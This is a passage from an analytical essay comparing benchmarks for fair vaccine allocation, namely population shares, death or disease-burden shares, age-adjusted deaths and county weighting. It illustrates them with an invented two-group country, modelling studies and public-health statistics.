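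Later events support the point about contracts, since rich countries bought most of their vaccine directly, and the United States and European countries gave up their COVAX doses. We still don't know whether they would have paid into a pool that guaranteed them no doses at the start. Heuberger and colleagues think need should have counted from the beginning, but they concede that a rule based on need alone made it much more likely that there would be no pool, and that more people would have died without one.

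### What the models compared

Herzog and colleagues do see one large advantage in population shares, and cite a model to support it. In *Estimating the effect of cooperative versus uncooperative strategies of COVID-19 vaccine allocation*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues modelled what would have happened if 3 billion doses of a single-dose vaccine had been available on 16 March 2020. In one scenario, high-income countries took the first 2 billion doses and the world shared the rest. In the other, countries received all 3 billion doses in proportion to their populations.

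With a vaccine that was 80% effective, hoarding prevented 33% of the deaths up to 1 September and population shares prevented 61%, nearly twice as many. That leaves 67% of the deaths under hoarding and 39% under population shares, so hoarding leads to about 1.7 times as many deaths. The team overstates this as twice as many in its summary on the MOBS Lab website.

This is good evidence against hoarding, but Chinazzi and colleagues did not test an allocation by need, so their result can't settle the dispute between WHO and its critics.

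Hogan, Winskill and colleagues (2021) come closer in *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine*. They simulated 2 billion doses of a two-dose vaccine, and let a computer search for the division that would prevent the most deaths:

| Division between countries | Who goes first within a country | Deaths prevented per million people worldwide |
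|---|---|---|
| Rich countries first | No age priority | 513 |
| By population | No age priority | 650 |
| By population | People over 65 | 1,324 |
| Computer's best division | Ages chosen by the computer | 1,672 |

Hogan and colleagues conclude that population shares are close to the best possible. "Close" seems generous, since the best division prevents 26% more deaths than population shares do, though they also show that the best division changes a good deal with the assumptions. More surprisingly, much depends on how each country uses its doses. Vaccinating older people first doubles the number of deaths prevented, even if each country's share stays the same.

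Joshi and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions in a simpler model with two populations, and measured outcomes mostly by infections. In the most basic version, concentrating a moderate supply of doses on one population was often best, because this can bring that population near the level of immunity at which an outbreak dies out. But the advantage was usually small. It shrank or reversed when they added realistic complications, and a planner who misjudged how many people were already immune could do considerably worse by concentrating doses. Dividing doses by population was about as good as the alternatives, or better, in most of the conditions they tried. The Madagascar study also found that dividing doses among the country's regions by population reduced deaths the most.

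These models support the weaker premise, that population is a sensible guide when we know little about where the virus will strike. They don't resolve the complaint about New Zealand, because the critics' best cases are countries that had kept the virus out. Hogan and colleagues modelled broadly similar epidemics across countries, and Joshi and colleagues started every simulation with the virus already spreading in both populations.

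### An equal chance for those who would die

The HIV analogy is weaker than it looks, because doctors prescribe HIV drugs to people they know have HIV, but nobody knows which people given a COVID-19 vaccine would have died without it.

Suppose we want everyone who would die without the good to have the same chance of getting it, wherever they live. Group *i* has $N_i$ people and receives $v_i$ doses, which it hands out at random. Each member's chance of a dose is then $v_i/N_i$. The people who would otherwise die have this chance too, since nobody can pick them out. For the chance to be the same in every group, we need

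$$\frac{v_i}{N_i} = \frac{V}{N}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{v_i}{V} = \frac{N_i}{N}$$

where $V$ is the total number of doses. So each group must get exactly its population share.

In the invented country, allocating doses by population gives anyone who would otherwise die a 30% chance of getting one. If doses were allocated by deaths, with 12 million going to A and 18 million to B, the chance would be 48% in A and 24% in B. Of two people who would die without the vaccine, the one in A would be twice as likely to get it, just because a larger share of people in A are at risk.

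Now suppose the good is a treatment that only patients receive. If group *i* has $P_i$ patients and gets $t_i$ courses, a patient's chance of treatment is $t_i/P_i$. To make this chance equal across groups, we have to divide the courses in proportion to the number of patients. Say there are 50,000 courses for 100,000 patients, 40% of whom live in A. If we divided the courses in proportion to population, a patient in A would have a 31% chance of treatment and a patient in B a 62.5% chance. That is clearly unfair, which is why the HIV example is persuasive.

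The same principle therefore gives population shares for the vaccine and patient shares for the drug. Someone can consistently reject population shares for HIV drugs and accept them for a vaccine, so the analogy doesn't show that WHO misunderstood equal concern.

The derivation is seriously limited because countries did not hand out vaccine at random. Suppose both groups in the invented country vaccinate their oldest members first. If doses are split by population, they now reach 56% of the people in A who would otherwise die and 75% of those in B, because more of A's deaths are among the young. A would need 10.7 million doses, or 36% of the supply, to bring the chance to 64% in both groups. That 36% is much nearer to A's 40% share of deaths than to its 25% share of the population.

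The critics also have a reply when the doses go out at random, because the derivation defeats their analogy but not the objection behind it. With equal chances of a dose, people in A still die at twice the rate of people in B. Anyone who thinks greater danger gives a person a stronger claim will want A to get more, whatever chance each person who would die has of getting a dose.

Computer scientists have studied a more general form of the equal-chance principle. Donahue and Kleinberg (2019), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, call an allocation fair if a person who needs the resource has the same probability of receiving it in every group. The planner must place the resources before knowing how many people will need them. If $C$ is the uncertain number in need and $v$ is the number of units in the group, the probability is

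$$q = \frac{E[\min(C, v)]}{E[C]}$$

where $E$ means the average over all the possibilities. The numerator is the average number of people served, and it contains a minimum because spare units help nobody. If everyone in the group counts as needing a dose, $C$ is just the population, and equal chances mean population shares. If only patients count, and there are never more courses than patients, equal chances mean shares of the average number of patients.

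Their example has two villages, which we call East and West. In any week there is a 40% chance that storms cut power to two houses in East, and a 70% chance that they cut power to three in West. Otherwise nobody in that village loses power. A committee has two generators, each able to power one house, and can't move them after a storm.

| Generators in East and West | Chance for a house in need, East | Chance for a house in need, West | Houses served per week, on average |
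|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0% | 67% | 1.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 2 and 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |

None of these is fair by the definition. The committee could equalize chances with a lottery that puts one generator in each village 80% of the time and both in West the other 20%. Every house in need would have a 40% chance of being served, and the average number of houses served would be 1.16. East would get 40% of the generators on average although it has only 28% of the expected need, because a generator there is more often idle. So when need is uncertain and the good can go to waste, equal chances may not match shares of population or expected need.

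The lottery also serves fewer houses than putting both generators in West. Donahue and Kleinberg show that the size of this loss depends on how demand varies. Some common patterns of demand produce no loss, but for others the loss can be arbitrarily large if the chances must be exactly equal.

Donahue and Kleinberg were building on *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, in which Elzayn and colleagues (2018) studied the same kind of problem with two differences. Elzayn and colleagues weighted the chance of being served by time period, while Donahue and Kleinberg count each person equally, which fits the idea of individual claims better. Elzayn and colleagues also assumed that the planner doesn't know the pattern of need and learns only how many people received the resource. Such a planner can't tell how many people went without, which is a real danger for any benchmark based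 on recorded need, but not for one based on a census.

### Which population?

Even people who agree on population have to decide whom to count. In the invented country, the choice makes a large difference to A:

| People counted | A's share | A's doses, out of 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25.0% | 7.5 million |
| Under 65 | 28.6% | 8.6 million |
| Over 65 | 16.7% | 5.0 million |

The argument for population share depends on each person counted having a use for the good. The American decision to count only adults fits this fairly well, since regulators had not yet authorised a vaccine for most children. But states with many children, such as Utah, received fewer doses than a count of the whole population would have given them.

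Counting only people over 65, as a short-lived proposal did in January 2021, has to be justified by need rather than by equal claims. Younger adults could use the vaccine too, so leaving them out means judging, perhaps rightly, that older people have a stronger claim because they are in more danger. The proposal also considered how fast each state was using its doses, which has nothing to do with equal claims.

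A count of people over 65 is also a crude measure of need. Using it in the invented country would provide a dose for every person over 65 and for nobody else. Half of the people in A who would otherwise die are under 65, compared with a sixth of those in B, so the count would leave out A's higher death rate among younger people.

Something similar happens between countries. Hogan and colleagues compared a division by total population with a division by the number of people over 65, with older people going first in both cases:

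| Countries | Deaths prevented per million, total population | Deaths prevented per million, people over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 1,389 | 2,238 |
| Upper-middle-income | 1,270 | 1,285 |
| Lower-middle-income | 1,374 | 1,237 |
| Low-income | 1,221 | 918 |
| World | 1,324 | 1,386 |

Allocating vaccine by the number of people over 65, instead of by total population, prevents about 5% more deaths worldwide, but low-income countries lose a quarter of their benefit and high-income countries gain 61%. Emanuel and colleagues object to a similar proposal to count health workers, people over 65 and people with other illnesses. Poor countries have fewer old people partly because their people die younger, and fewer health workers because their health systems are weaker, so the count would give them less vaccine because of disadvantages they already have. That seems a strong reason to use total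 population when allocating vaccine between countries, even for someone who would count the over-65s when allocating it within a country.

National counts can also miss people. WHO planned a separate stock of vaccine for refugees, asylum seekers and others a government might leave out. It also intended to monitor countries' plans to avoid counting anyone twice.

American courts have faced the same problem in cases about discrimination in hiring. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a suburban St Louis school district of discriminating against Black teachers. In the 1973–74 school year, 1.8% of the district's teachers were Black. The trial court compared the staff with the pupils, about 2% of whom were Black, and found nothing wrong. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have compared the staff with qualified teachers in the area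 from which the district could recruit.

But the two sides disagreed about which area to use. Black teachers made up 15.4% of all teachers in St Louis County and the city together, and 5.7% in the county alone. The district wanted to leave out the city because the city's schools were trying to keep their staff half Black, which might have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs.

The law had covered public employers only since 1972, so the Court looked at the 405 teachers hired in the next two school years. Fifteen of them, or 3.7%, were Black.

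| Pool of teachers | Black share of pool | Expected Black hires out of 405 | Actual hires | Fair-share ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County and city | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 0.24 |
| County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 0.65 |

The Court calculated how likely such shortfalls were to arise by chance. Against the larger pool, the gap was more than six standard deviations, which is practically impossible if the district hired without regard to race. Against the smaller pool, it was less than two, which could easily be chance. The Court left the choice of pool open and sent the case back for the trial court to find out, among other things, how far the city's policy had affected the supply of Black teachers to the suburbs.

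The trial court could settle that with evidence because the law had already fixed the purpose of the comparison, which was to find out whether the district had treated Black applicants worse than white ones. Nobody had fixed the purpose in the vaccine dispute. Evidence can show how many people over 65 live in each state, but not whether a 70-year-old has a stronger claim to a dose than a 40-year-old.

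## Share of deaths or disease burden as the benchmark

If greater danger gives a person a stronger claim to a vaccine, deaths are the obvious way to measure that danger. According to Pathak and colleagues, Melinda Gates, a prominent funder of vaccine development, suggested in June 2020 that Black Americans should be vaccinated next after health workers. The death figures seem to support this, but they could do so for at least three reasons, which don't always favour the same people.

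### Three reasons to count the dead

Past deaths may show present need. Where many people are dying, many others are usually ill, and hospitals run short of beds and staff. Past deaths may also support a claim to compensation, because a group that has lost many people has suffered a harm that others have not. Or they may help predict who will die next. The American Action Forum uses this last reason to prefer deaths to population as the benchmark, arguing that the vaccine is worth more to people who are more likely to catch the disease and die of it.

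In August 2020 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told the National Academies committee planning the vaccine's allocation that the hardest-hit communities might no longer need priority if they had already had enough infections to become largely immune.

Suppose the expected deaths in the invented country are those that would occur if everyone eventually caught the disease. Before any vaccine arrives, a first wave infects half of A and a tenth of B, evenly across ages, and the survivors become immune. It kills 20,000 people in A and 6,000 in B, so A has 77% of the deaths so far. The deaths still to come are 20,000 in A and 54,000 in B, so A has only 27% of those.

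If past deaths justify compensation, A should get 23.1 million of the 30 million doses. If they matter only as a predictor, they are a poor one here, and A should get 8.1 million. The larger allocation would also waste at least 10.6 million doses on people who are already immune, because only 12.5 million people in A are still susceptible.

Lipsitch's objection is sound in principle, but immunity has to be very uneven to cancel a large difference in risk. In Pathak and colleagues' figures, Black and Indigenous Americans had died at about 1.8 times the rate of everyone else. If the cause of that difference persisted, their future death rate would match everyone else's only once the fraction of them still susceptible was 56% (1/1.8) of the fraction among everyone else. Even if nobody else were immune, about 44% of them would have to be. Far fewer than 44% of Americans had caught the virus by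 August 2020.

The weak point in this reply is its assumption that the cause of a group's high death rate would continue. The rate would probably stay high if the group's members were dying because they worked in crowded places, but if it was high because the virus reached their cities first, it could fall without anyone becoming immune.

Present need depends on what is being distributed as well as on the epidemic. During the first wave in the invented country, A has most of the patients, so it should get most of the hospital beds and drugs. A vaccine that takes weeks to work does little for those patients, and by the time it protects anyone, the danger may have moved to B.

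Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, is different because vaccination soon after exposure can still prevent it. VaccineNation describes a 2023 proposal for sharing mpox vaccine between countries according to the Fair Priority Model. Each country would first get enough doses for people recently exposed, estimated from its current case numbers and their expected growth. Doses for people who hadn't been exposed would come later. So for this vaccine, present need is a reasonable guide, though cases measure it better than deaths.

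A more basic problem with the compensation argument is that the people who suffered the worst harm are dead. In the invented country's first wave, one person in 1,250 in A died. Most of the doses given to A as compensation would therefore go to people who had lost no close relative, while bereaved families in B waited. Money might compensate those families without taking protection away from anyone still in danger.

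One could reply that the claim belongs to the group, because the deaths reflect a longer history of bad housing, bad jobs and poor medical care. Schmidt defends priority for groups that have suffered structural and historical disadvantage. On this view, the disadvantage grounds the claim, and deaths are only evidence of it. They are fairly poor evidence, since a group can also have many deaths because its members are old or the virus reached it early.

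For a vaccine, prediction seems the best of the three reasons for using past deaths. It also gives them the least lasting importance, since an allocator with a good forecast could ignore them. Even a perfect forecast would not settle how to divide the doses. Giving everyone who would otherwise die an equal chance of a dose can result in population shares, and the people most likely to die are not always the people a dose would save.

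### Which period to count

By August 2020, New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Connecticut had about 12% of the US population and more than a third of its COVID-19 deaths. The share of deaths can be derived from Pathak and colleagues' ratios, which imply each state's death rate relative to the national rate. Multiplying that relative rate by the state's share of the population gives its share of deaths.

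These shares were bound to change. About 170,000 Americans had died by mid-August, and about 300,000 had died by mid-December, when the first doses went out. If $d$ is a state's share of the deaths up to August, $e$ is its share of the deaths after that, and $w$ is the fraction of all deaths that came before August, then its new share is

$$wd + (1-w)e$$

Here $w$ is 170,000 ÷ 300,000, or about 0.57. The next table is a projection that assumes each state's share of the later deaths equalled its share of the population.

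| State | Share of population | Share of deaths, August | Projected share, December | Doses by August share, out of 20 million | Doses by December share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 6.0% | 19.3% | 13.5% | 3.9 million | 2.7 million |
| New Jersey | 2.7% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 1.9 million | 1.3 million |
| Massachusetts | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3.9% | 1.0 million | 0.8 million |
| Texas | 8.6% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
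| Montana | 0.32% | 0.05% | 0.17% | 10,000 | 33,000 |

New York loses the most doses, and Montana's allocation more than triples. The true changes for these states were probably larger, because the north-east had a fairly quiet autumn while the virus spread through the interior.

The racial shares of deaths also changed, in real counts from two dates. In the 2020 figures that Cowger and colleagues used, Black people made up 22.4% of deaths and white people 52.3%. In the figures the American Action Forum used in early 2021, the shares were 14.9% and 61.3%. If 100 million doses were allocated by share of deaths, Black people would have received 7.5 million fewer under the later figures. Black people made up 5.4% of early recipients, which is 0.24 times their earlier share of deaths and 0.36 times their later one. Both ratios are far below 1, but an official could make the shortfall look noticeably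 smaller by waiting for new data.

The reason for counting deaths should determine the period counted. For compensation, the count should include every death since the epidemic began, because a claim to compensation does not expire. For present need, it should cover the last few weeks. Predicting the next wave also requires recent deaths, along with other information that improves the forecast, such as the number of people already immune. The cumulative totals that officials and newspapers most often quoted are best suited to compensation, although few people who quoted them were asking for it.

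### What "burden" counts

Many people prefer to speak of a disease's burden, since diseases also do harm without killing. But burden can mean several things:

- Incidence is the number of new cases in a period.
- Prevalence is the number of people who have the disease at a given time.
- Mortality is the number of deaths.
- Years of life lost (YLL) weights each death by the years the person could still have expected to live.
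- Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) add the years people live with the illness, weighted by its severity.

If $n_a$ people die at age $a$, and people of that age can expect $L_a$ more years, then

$$\text{YLL} = \sum_a n_a L_a, \qquad \text{DALYs} = \text{YLL} + \text{YLD}$$

where YLD, the years lived with disability, is the number of people affected times the years they are ill times a severity weight between 0 and 1. A year with a condition weighted 0.5 counts as much as half a year lost to death.

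In the invented country, suppose each death under 65 means 45 years of life lost and each death over 65 means 12. A loses 20,000 × 45 + 20,000 × 12 = 1.14 million years, and B loses 10,000 × 45 + 50,000 × 12 = 1.05 million. A's share of the years lost is 52%, although it has only 40% of the deaths and a quarter of the people.

Now suppose that infections are spread evenly across the population, and that the disease also leaves a million people, spread just as evenly, ill for a year with a severity weight of 0.5. This adds 125,000 years to A's burden and 375,000 to B's.

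| Measure of burden | A's share | A's doses, out of 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | 25% | 7.5 million |
| Deaths | 40% | 12.0 million |
| Years of life lost | 52% | 15.6 million |
| DALYs | 47% | 14.1 million |

An official who announces an allocation "by disease burden" could give A any of these amounts. The largest exceeds the smallest by 8.1 million doses, which is more than the difference between A's allocation by population and its allocation by deaths.

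Each measure depends on a judgement about what matters. Counting deaths treats the loss of a 30-year-old and the loss of an 80-year-old as equal. Counting years of life lost gives the younger death more weight, and DALYs require someone to decide how bad a year of breathlessness is compared with a year of life lost. The choice of life expectancy table also affects the result. If people in A die younger and we use their own life expectancies, say 40 and 9 remaining years instead of 45 and 12, A's share of the years lost falls from 52% to 48%, and A would get fewer doses because its people already die younger. Using one standard table for everybody avoids this, which seems a good reason to do so.

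### Research money and disease burden

The longest-running comparisons of funding with burden come from medical research. In the 1990s, members of Congress complained that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, was not spending its money on the diseases that did the most harm. Gross, Anderson and Powe tested this in a 1999 article in the New England Journal of Medicine by comparing the NIH's 1996 funding for 29 diseases with several measures of each disease's burden in 1994.

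Funding had no significant relation to incidence or prevalence. Its correlation was 0.40 with deaths, 0.42 with years of life lost and 0.62 with DALYs. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the fraction of the variation in funding that the measure accounts for.)

Gross and colleagues used deaths, years of life lost and disability-adjusted life years separately to predict how much funding each disease should have received. For some diseases the verdict depended on the measure. But by all three measures, AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received generous funding, while chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, conditions around birth and peptic ulcer received relatively little. A verdict that holds under every plausible measure is much harder to dismiss, and anyone using burden as a benchmark could run the same check.

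According to *Comparing Pediatric Dermatology Research Funded by the US National Institutes of Health*, DALYs accounted for 39% of the variation in funding in the 1999 study and 33% when the study was repeated with 2006 funding, so the match between funding and disease burden did not improve.

Carter and Gevorkian (2024) are the most recent to repeat the comparison with several measures, in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding*. They compared funding and burden for 27 diseases in each year from 2009 to 2019, and reanalysed the figures for the two earlier periods. They left AIDS out of their main results because its very high funding and low burden distorted them.

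| Measure of burden | Variation accounted for, 1999 study | Average over 13 years, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | No significant relation | 2% |
| Prevalence | No significant relation | 9% |
| Deaths | 16% | 6% |
| Years of life lost | 18% | 6% |
| DALYs | 39% | 13% |

By 2019 no measure accounted for more than about 5%. Carter and Gevorkian attribute the recent decline to Alzheimer's disease, because Congress greatly increased funding for it from 2016 although the disease's share of the burden had not changed.

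I would not read the two columns as a steady collapse, since the methods differ. -->

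## Age-adjusted deaths as the benchmark

In the invented country, a third of the people in B are over 65, compared with a fifth in A, which is one reason B has more deaths. A plain count of deaths reflects both how dangerous the disease is at a given age and how many old people a group has. Statisticians have separated the two since the 1840s by adjusting death rates for age, usually by direct standardisation.

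### Direct standardisation

The method has three steps. First, find each group's death rate in each age band. Next, choose a standard population, which is a fixed list of the fraction of people in each band. Then multiply each rate by the standard fraction for its band and add up the results. As Katanoda, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Age Standardization in Health Statistics*, define it, the adjusted rate is a weighted average of the rates by age:

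$$R_g = \sum_i w_i m_{gi}$$

Here $m_{gi}$ is the death rate of group *g* in age band *i*, and $w_i$ is the fraction of the standard population in that band. Every group gets the same weights, so a difference between two adjusted rates can only come from different death rates at some age.

The invented country as a whole is 70% under 65, so we can use that as the standard. Per 1,000 people:

- A: 0.70 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 4.0 = 1.90
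- B: 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 2.0 = 0.74

The crude rates (the ordinary ones, without adjustment) are 1.60 and 0.80. Adjusting for age therefore raises A's relative risk from 2.0 to about 2.6. To get a share of deaths, we multiply each adjusted rate by the number of people in the group:

| Group | People | Adjusted rate per 1,000 | Adjusted deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 million | 1.90 | 47,500 | 46% |
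| B | 75 million | 0.74 | 55,500 | 54% |

A's share of crude deaths was 40%. Allocating the 30 million doses by age-adjusted rather than crude deaths would raise A's allocation from 12 million to 13.8 million.

### Choosing the standard population

Other standards give other answers:

| Standard population | A's rate | B's rate | A's relative risk | A's share of adjusted deaths | A's doses, out of 30 million |
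|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% under 65 | 1.30 | 0.38 | 3.4 | 53% | 16.0 million |
| 80% under 65 (A's own mix) | 1.60 | 0.56 | 2.9 | 49% | 14.6 million |
| 70% under 65 (whole country) | 1.90 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 46% | 13.8 million |
| 50% under 65 | 2.50 | 1.10 | 2.3 | 43% | 12.9 million |

The standard matters because A's disadvantage is not the same at every age. People under 65 in A are five times as likely to die as those in B, but people over 65 are only twice as likely. The overall relative risk is a weighted average of 5 and 2, and a younger standard puts more weight on the 5. If people in A were three times as likely to die at every age, their adjusted relative risk would be 3 whatever the standard.

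The United States changed its standard at the end of the 1990s. Since 1943 its health statisticians had used the age structure of 1940, and they replaced it with that of 2000, which nearly doubled the weight on people over 65, from about 7% to 13%. Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, worked out what this would do to the death rates for 1995, from all causes and per 100,000 people:

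| Standard | White | Black | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 476.9 | 765.7 | 1.6 | 288.8 |
| 2000 | 890.0 | 1,224.5 | 1.4 | 334.5 |

Both rows describe the same deaths. Black Americans under 25 died at twice the rate of white Americans of that age, but over 65 the ratio was only 1.1, so using an older standard population makes the inequality look smaller when it is measured as a ratio. It looks larger when measured as an absolute difference, because death rates are much higher among the old.

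In *Changing to the 2000 Standard Million*, Krieger and Williams (2001) asked whether apparent declines in health inequality were real. They recalculated several health measures with the 1940, 1970 and 2000 standards. Replacing the 1940 standard with the 2000 one markedly reduced the relative risk of fair or poor self-reported health for poor Americans compared with high-income Americans. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Thurber, Thandrayen and colleagues (2021) point out that the Black–white death ratio had been 1.6 in 1950 as well. Someone who compared the 1.4 calculated with the 2000 standard to the earlier 1.6 would see progress where there had been none, and might cut programmes because of it.

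Changing the standard would have a modest effect on an allocation. Suppose a country has only two groups, one of them an eighth of the population. If the change lowers that group's relative risk from 1.6 to 1.4, its share of the adjusted deaths falls from about 18.6% to about 16.7%. It would then receive nearly 2 million fewer doses out of 100 million.

Anderson and Rosenberg write that no correct standard exists, and the New Zealand Ministry of Health (2018) reports the World Health Organization's view that the choice is arbitrary. Statisticians do advise against a standard with an age mix that would be abnormal for the populations being compared, but the reasons for choosing among the sensible ones are mostly administrative. American agencies were using at least three different standards in the 1990s and wanted a single one, which, according to Katanoda and colleagues, they now have no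 plans to replace. The International Agency for Research on Cancer still uses a world standard from 1960, partly because it found that the newer one gave much the same relative risks for four common cancers. These are good reasons when the aim is to follow a disease over decades, but they have no bearing on who should get a vaccine.

Some researchers argue for a standard population on moral grounds. Thurber and colleagues object to adjusting the death rates of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people to the age structure of Australia as a whole, where 97% of people are not Indigenous. In their view, this treats the majority as normal. It also produces a rate that nobody experiences. The adjusted rate for 2016 was 908 deaths per 100,000, while the actual rate was 414. They would rather publish rates for each age, or use the Indigenous population as the standard if a single figure is needed.

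| Standard | Indigenous rate | Non-Indigenous rate | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 908 | 565 | 1.61 | 343 |
| Indigenous | 418 | 204 | 2.05 | 214 |

Their case for publishing figures that communities can recognise seems strong. They also argue that if the inequality is larger than people thought, funding should rise to match. This argument is weaker because the inequality is larger under an Indigenous standard only when measured as a ratio. A finance minister who measured it as a difference could use the same table to argue for a funding cut.

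### When crude and adjusted figures disagree

In New Zealand between 1996 and 2000, Māori had higher death rates than non-Māori in every age band, from 1.4 times as high among people over 65 to 2.8 times among those aged 45 to 64. Yet their crude death rate was lower, 490 per 100,000 a year against 762, because relatively few Māori were old. In *Age standardisation*, Robson, Purdie and colleagues (2007) adjusted the rates for age and got a relative risk of 2.24 with the Māori population as the standard, 2.10 with the 1960 world standard and 2.02 with its newer replacement.

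From their figures, we calculate that Māori were about 14.5% of the population and 9.8% of deaths, but between 25% and 28% of age-adjusted deaths, depending on the standard. If a health fund gave Māori exactly their population share, its fair-share ratio would be about 1.5 by crude deaths and between 0.5 and 0.6 by age-adjusted deaths. The choice of standard changes the ratio much less than the choice of whether to adjust for age.

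American COVID-19 deaths shifted to a similar pattern in 2021. *Provisional COVID-19 Age-Adjusted Death Rates, by Race and Ethnicity* (Truman, Chang and Moonesinghe, 2022) gives the number of deaths, the population and the age-adjusted rate for each group. The other columns are calculated from these figures. Rates are per 100,000 people.

| Group | Crude rate, 2021 | Adjusted rate, 2021 | Share of population | Share of deaths | Share of adjusted deaths |
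|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 136 | 90 | 59.7% | 65.2% | 51% |
| Black | 132 | 133 | 12.6% | 13.3% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 111 | 154 | 18.6% | 16.5% | 27% |

White people had the highest crude rate of the three groups and the lowest age-adjusted rate. Overall, white Americans were slightly more likely to die of COVID-19 that year than Black Americans, because white Americans are older on average. If the groups had the same mix of ages, the Black death rate would have been about one and a half times the white rate.

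The crude ranking had been different in 2020, when the Black rate was 136 and the white and Hispanic rates were both about 106. Between the two years, the adjusted rate rose by 35% for white people and fell by 6% for Black people. These changes reversed the crude comparison but only narrowed the inequality between people of the same age. The reversal lasted, and in 2023 APM Research Lab's *The color of coronavirus* reported that the crude rate for the whole pandemic was slightly higher for white people than for Black people, at 381 and 377 deaths per 100,000. According to KFF, adjusted rates by the end of 2022 were still 1.6 times as high for Black people as for white people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people.

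Truman and colleagues conclude that communities should receive vaccines and care "in proportion to their need". If need is measured by crude deaths in 2021, Hispanic people should get 16.5% of the doses, which is less than their share of the population. If it is measured by age-adjusted deaths, they should get 27%, or more than 10 million extra doses out of 100 million.

An "age-adjusted share" of deaths can be calculated in different ways. The rates in Truman and colleagues' study imply that white people had 43% of age-adjusted deaths in 2020, while the American Action Forum's comparison of early vaccinations implies about 30%. The two sources nearly agree on the unadjusted share (60% and 61%), so most of the gap must come from the adjustment.

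One possible explanation is that somebody averaged shares instead of rates. In the invented country, A has 67% of the deaths under 65 and 29% of the deaths over 65. Weighting those shares by the standard population, 70% under 65 and 30% over, gives A 55% instead of 46%. But there are 30,000 deaths in the younger band and 70,000 in the older one, so this method counts each younger death more than five times as heavily as each older death. That isn't an adjustment for age, though it may be defensible as a view about whose death is worse. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Health Disparities* (2021), a CDC web page, describes its adjusted shares as giving both the deaths and the population the same mix of ages in every group, which could well mean averaging shares.

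### Whether adjusted deaths can direct doses

Anderson and Rosenberg warn that an adjusted rate does not describe the risk in any real population. With the 70% standard, the calculation uses 7.5 million people over 65 for A, which has 5 million, and 22.5 million for B, which has 25 million. It therefore adds 2.5 million nonexistent people to A's share and leaves out 2.5 million real people from B's.

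This is a serious problem for allocating doses by age-adjusted deaths. A's 46% share is 13.8 million doses. If both groups vaccinate their oldest members first, A covers everyone over 65 and then 8.8 million younger people. In B, 8.8 million people over 65 get no dose, though each is twice as likely to die as the younger people vaccinated in A. Allocating by crude deaths has the same problem to a lesser degree, since A would get 1.8 million fewer doses.

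A defender of the adjusted share could reply that the objection Emanuel and colleagues made to counting the over-65s also applies to crude deaths, because a group that dies young has few old people left for the disease to kill. In the New Zealand figures, using crude deaths would give Māori less than their population share even though they are in more danger at every age. For someone who thinks, as Schmidt does, that historical disadvantage gives a group a claim, adjusted deaths are also better evidence of that disadvantage than crude deaths, because they don't depend on how old the group is.

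This reply shows that people in A may have a stronger claim than people of the same age in B, but not how many doses that claim justifies. A's allocation ranges from 12.9 million to 16.0 million in the table of standards, even though A's disadvantage is the same in every row. Similarly, the 28.7% of age-adjusted deaths that Pathak and colleagues report for Black and Indigenous Americans is good evidence of unequal danger at the same age, but a poor guide to the number of doses.

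Adjusted shares do better when the allocator has already decided how to divide the doses between age bands. Suppose the government reserves 15 million doses for people under 65 and 15 million for people over 65. It then only has to choose between people in the same band, where relative risk at a given age is what matters. If it divides each band's doses in proportion to expected deaths, A gets 10 million of the first 15 million and 4.3 million of the second. A's total of 14.3 million is 48% of the supply, close to its adjusted share.

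But this allocation did not need a standard population, because it used only the deaths that the government expects in each age band of the actual population. Anderson and Rosenberg call the comparison of rates age by age the most informative one, and recommend a single adjusted figure mainly because a long list of rates is unwieldy. A newspaper table may need one figure per group, but a government that can calculate an adjusted rate already has the rates by age and could use those instead.

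Some people may favour age-adjusted deaths because the adjustment gives more weight to the deaths of the young. Years of life lost would express that priority better, since it makes the extra weight explicit and counts real deaths.

### Adjusting for place

Statisticians can adjust for factors other than age, and in 2020 the CDC adjusted for geography. Its weighted population figures, which Cowger and colleagues criticised, used the same idea as age adjustment, but with counties instead of age bands.

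Two hypothetical counties have a million people each. Group X makes up 60% of the first county and 10% of the second, so X is 35% of the combined population. The virus kills 900 people in the first county and 100 in the second, and within each county everyone faces the same risk. X then has 540 + 10 = 550 of the 1,000 deaths, or 55%.

X accounts for 55% of deaths and 35% of the unweighted population, a ratio of 55 ÷ 35 = 1.57. The CDC's method gives the first county nine times the weight of the second because it had nine times the deaths. X's weighted population share is therefore 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%, and its ratio is 1.00. The unweighted ratio shows that X is dying at a high rate, but the weighted ratio shows that its members are in no more danger than their neighbours, so the whole difference comes from where people live.

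The CDC used the weighting because early deaths clustered in cities, where Black, Hispanic and Asian people make up a larger share of the population than they do nationally. It wanted to show differences in risk within the areas the virus had reached. That aim is reasonable because, if Black patients are dying more often than white patients in the same county, the cause may lie in their jobs, housing or medical care, and sending help to the county as a whole may not fix it.

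Cowger and colleagues object that this weighting adjusts away the effects of segregation. They argue that land theft, discriminatory lending and gentrification shaped where people of colour live and how crowded their homes are. They also object that the CDC was publishing shares of deaths beside the weighted population instead of death rates by race.

For Black and white people, as we saw, the weighting reversed which group looked harder hit. These are the ratios for the other main groups, again dividing each group's share of deaths by its share of the population:

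| Group | Share of deaths | Ratio, CDC's weighted population | Ratio, census population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 16.6% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 5.8% | 0.50 | 1.02 |
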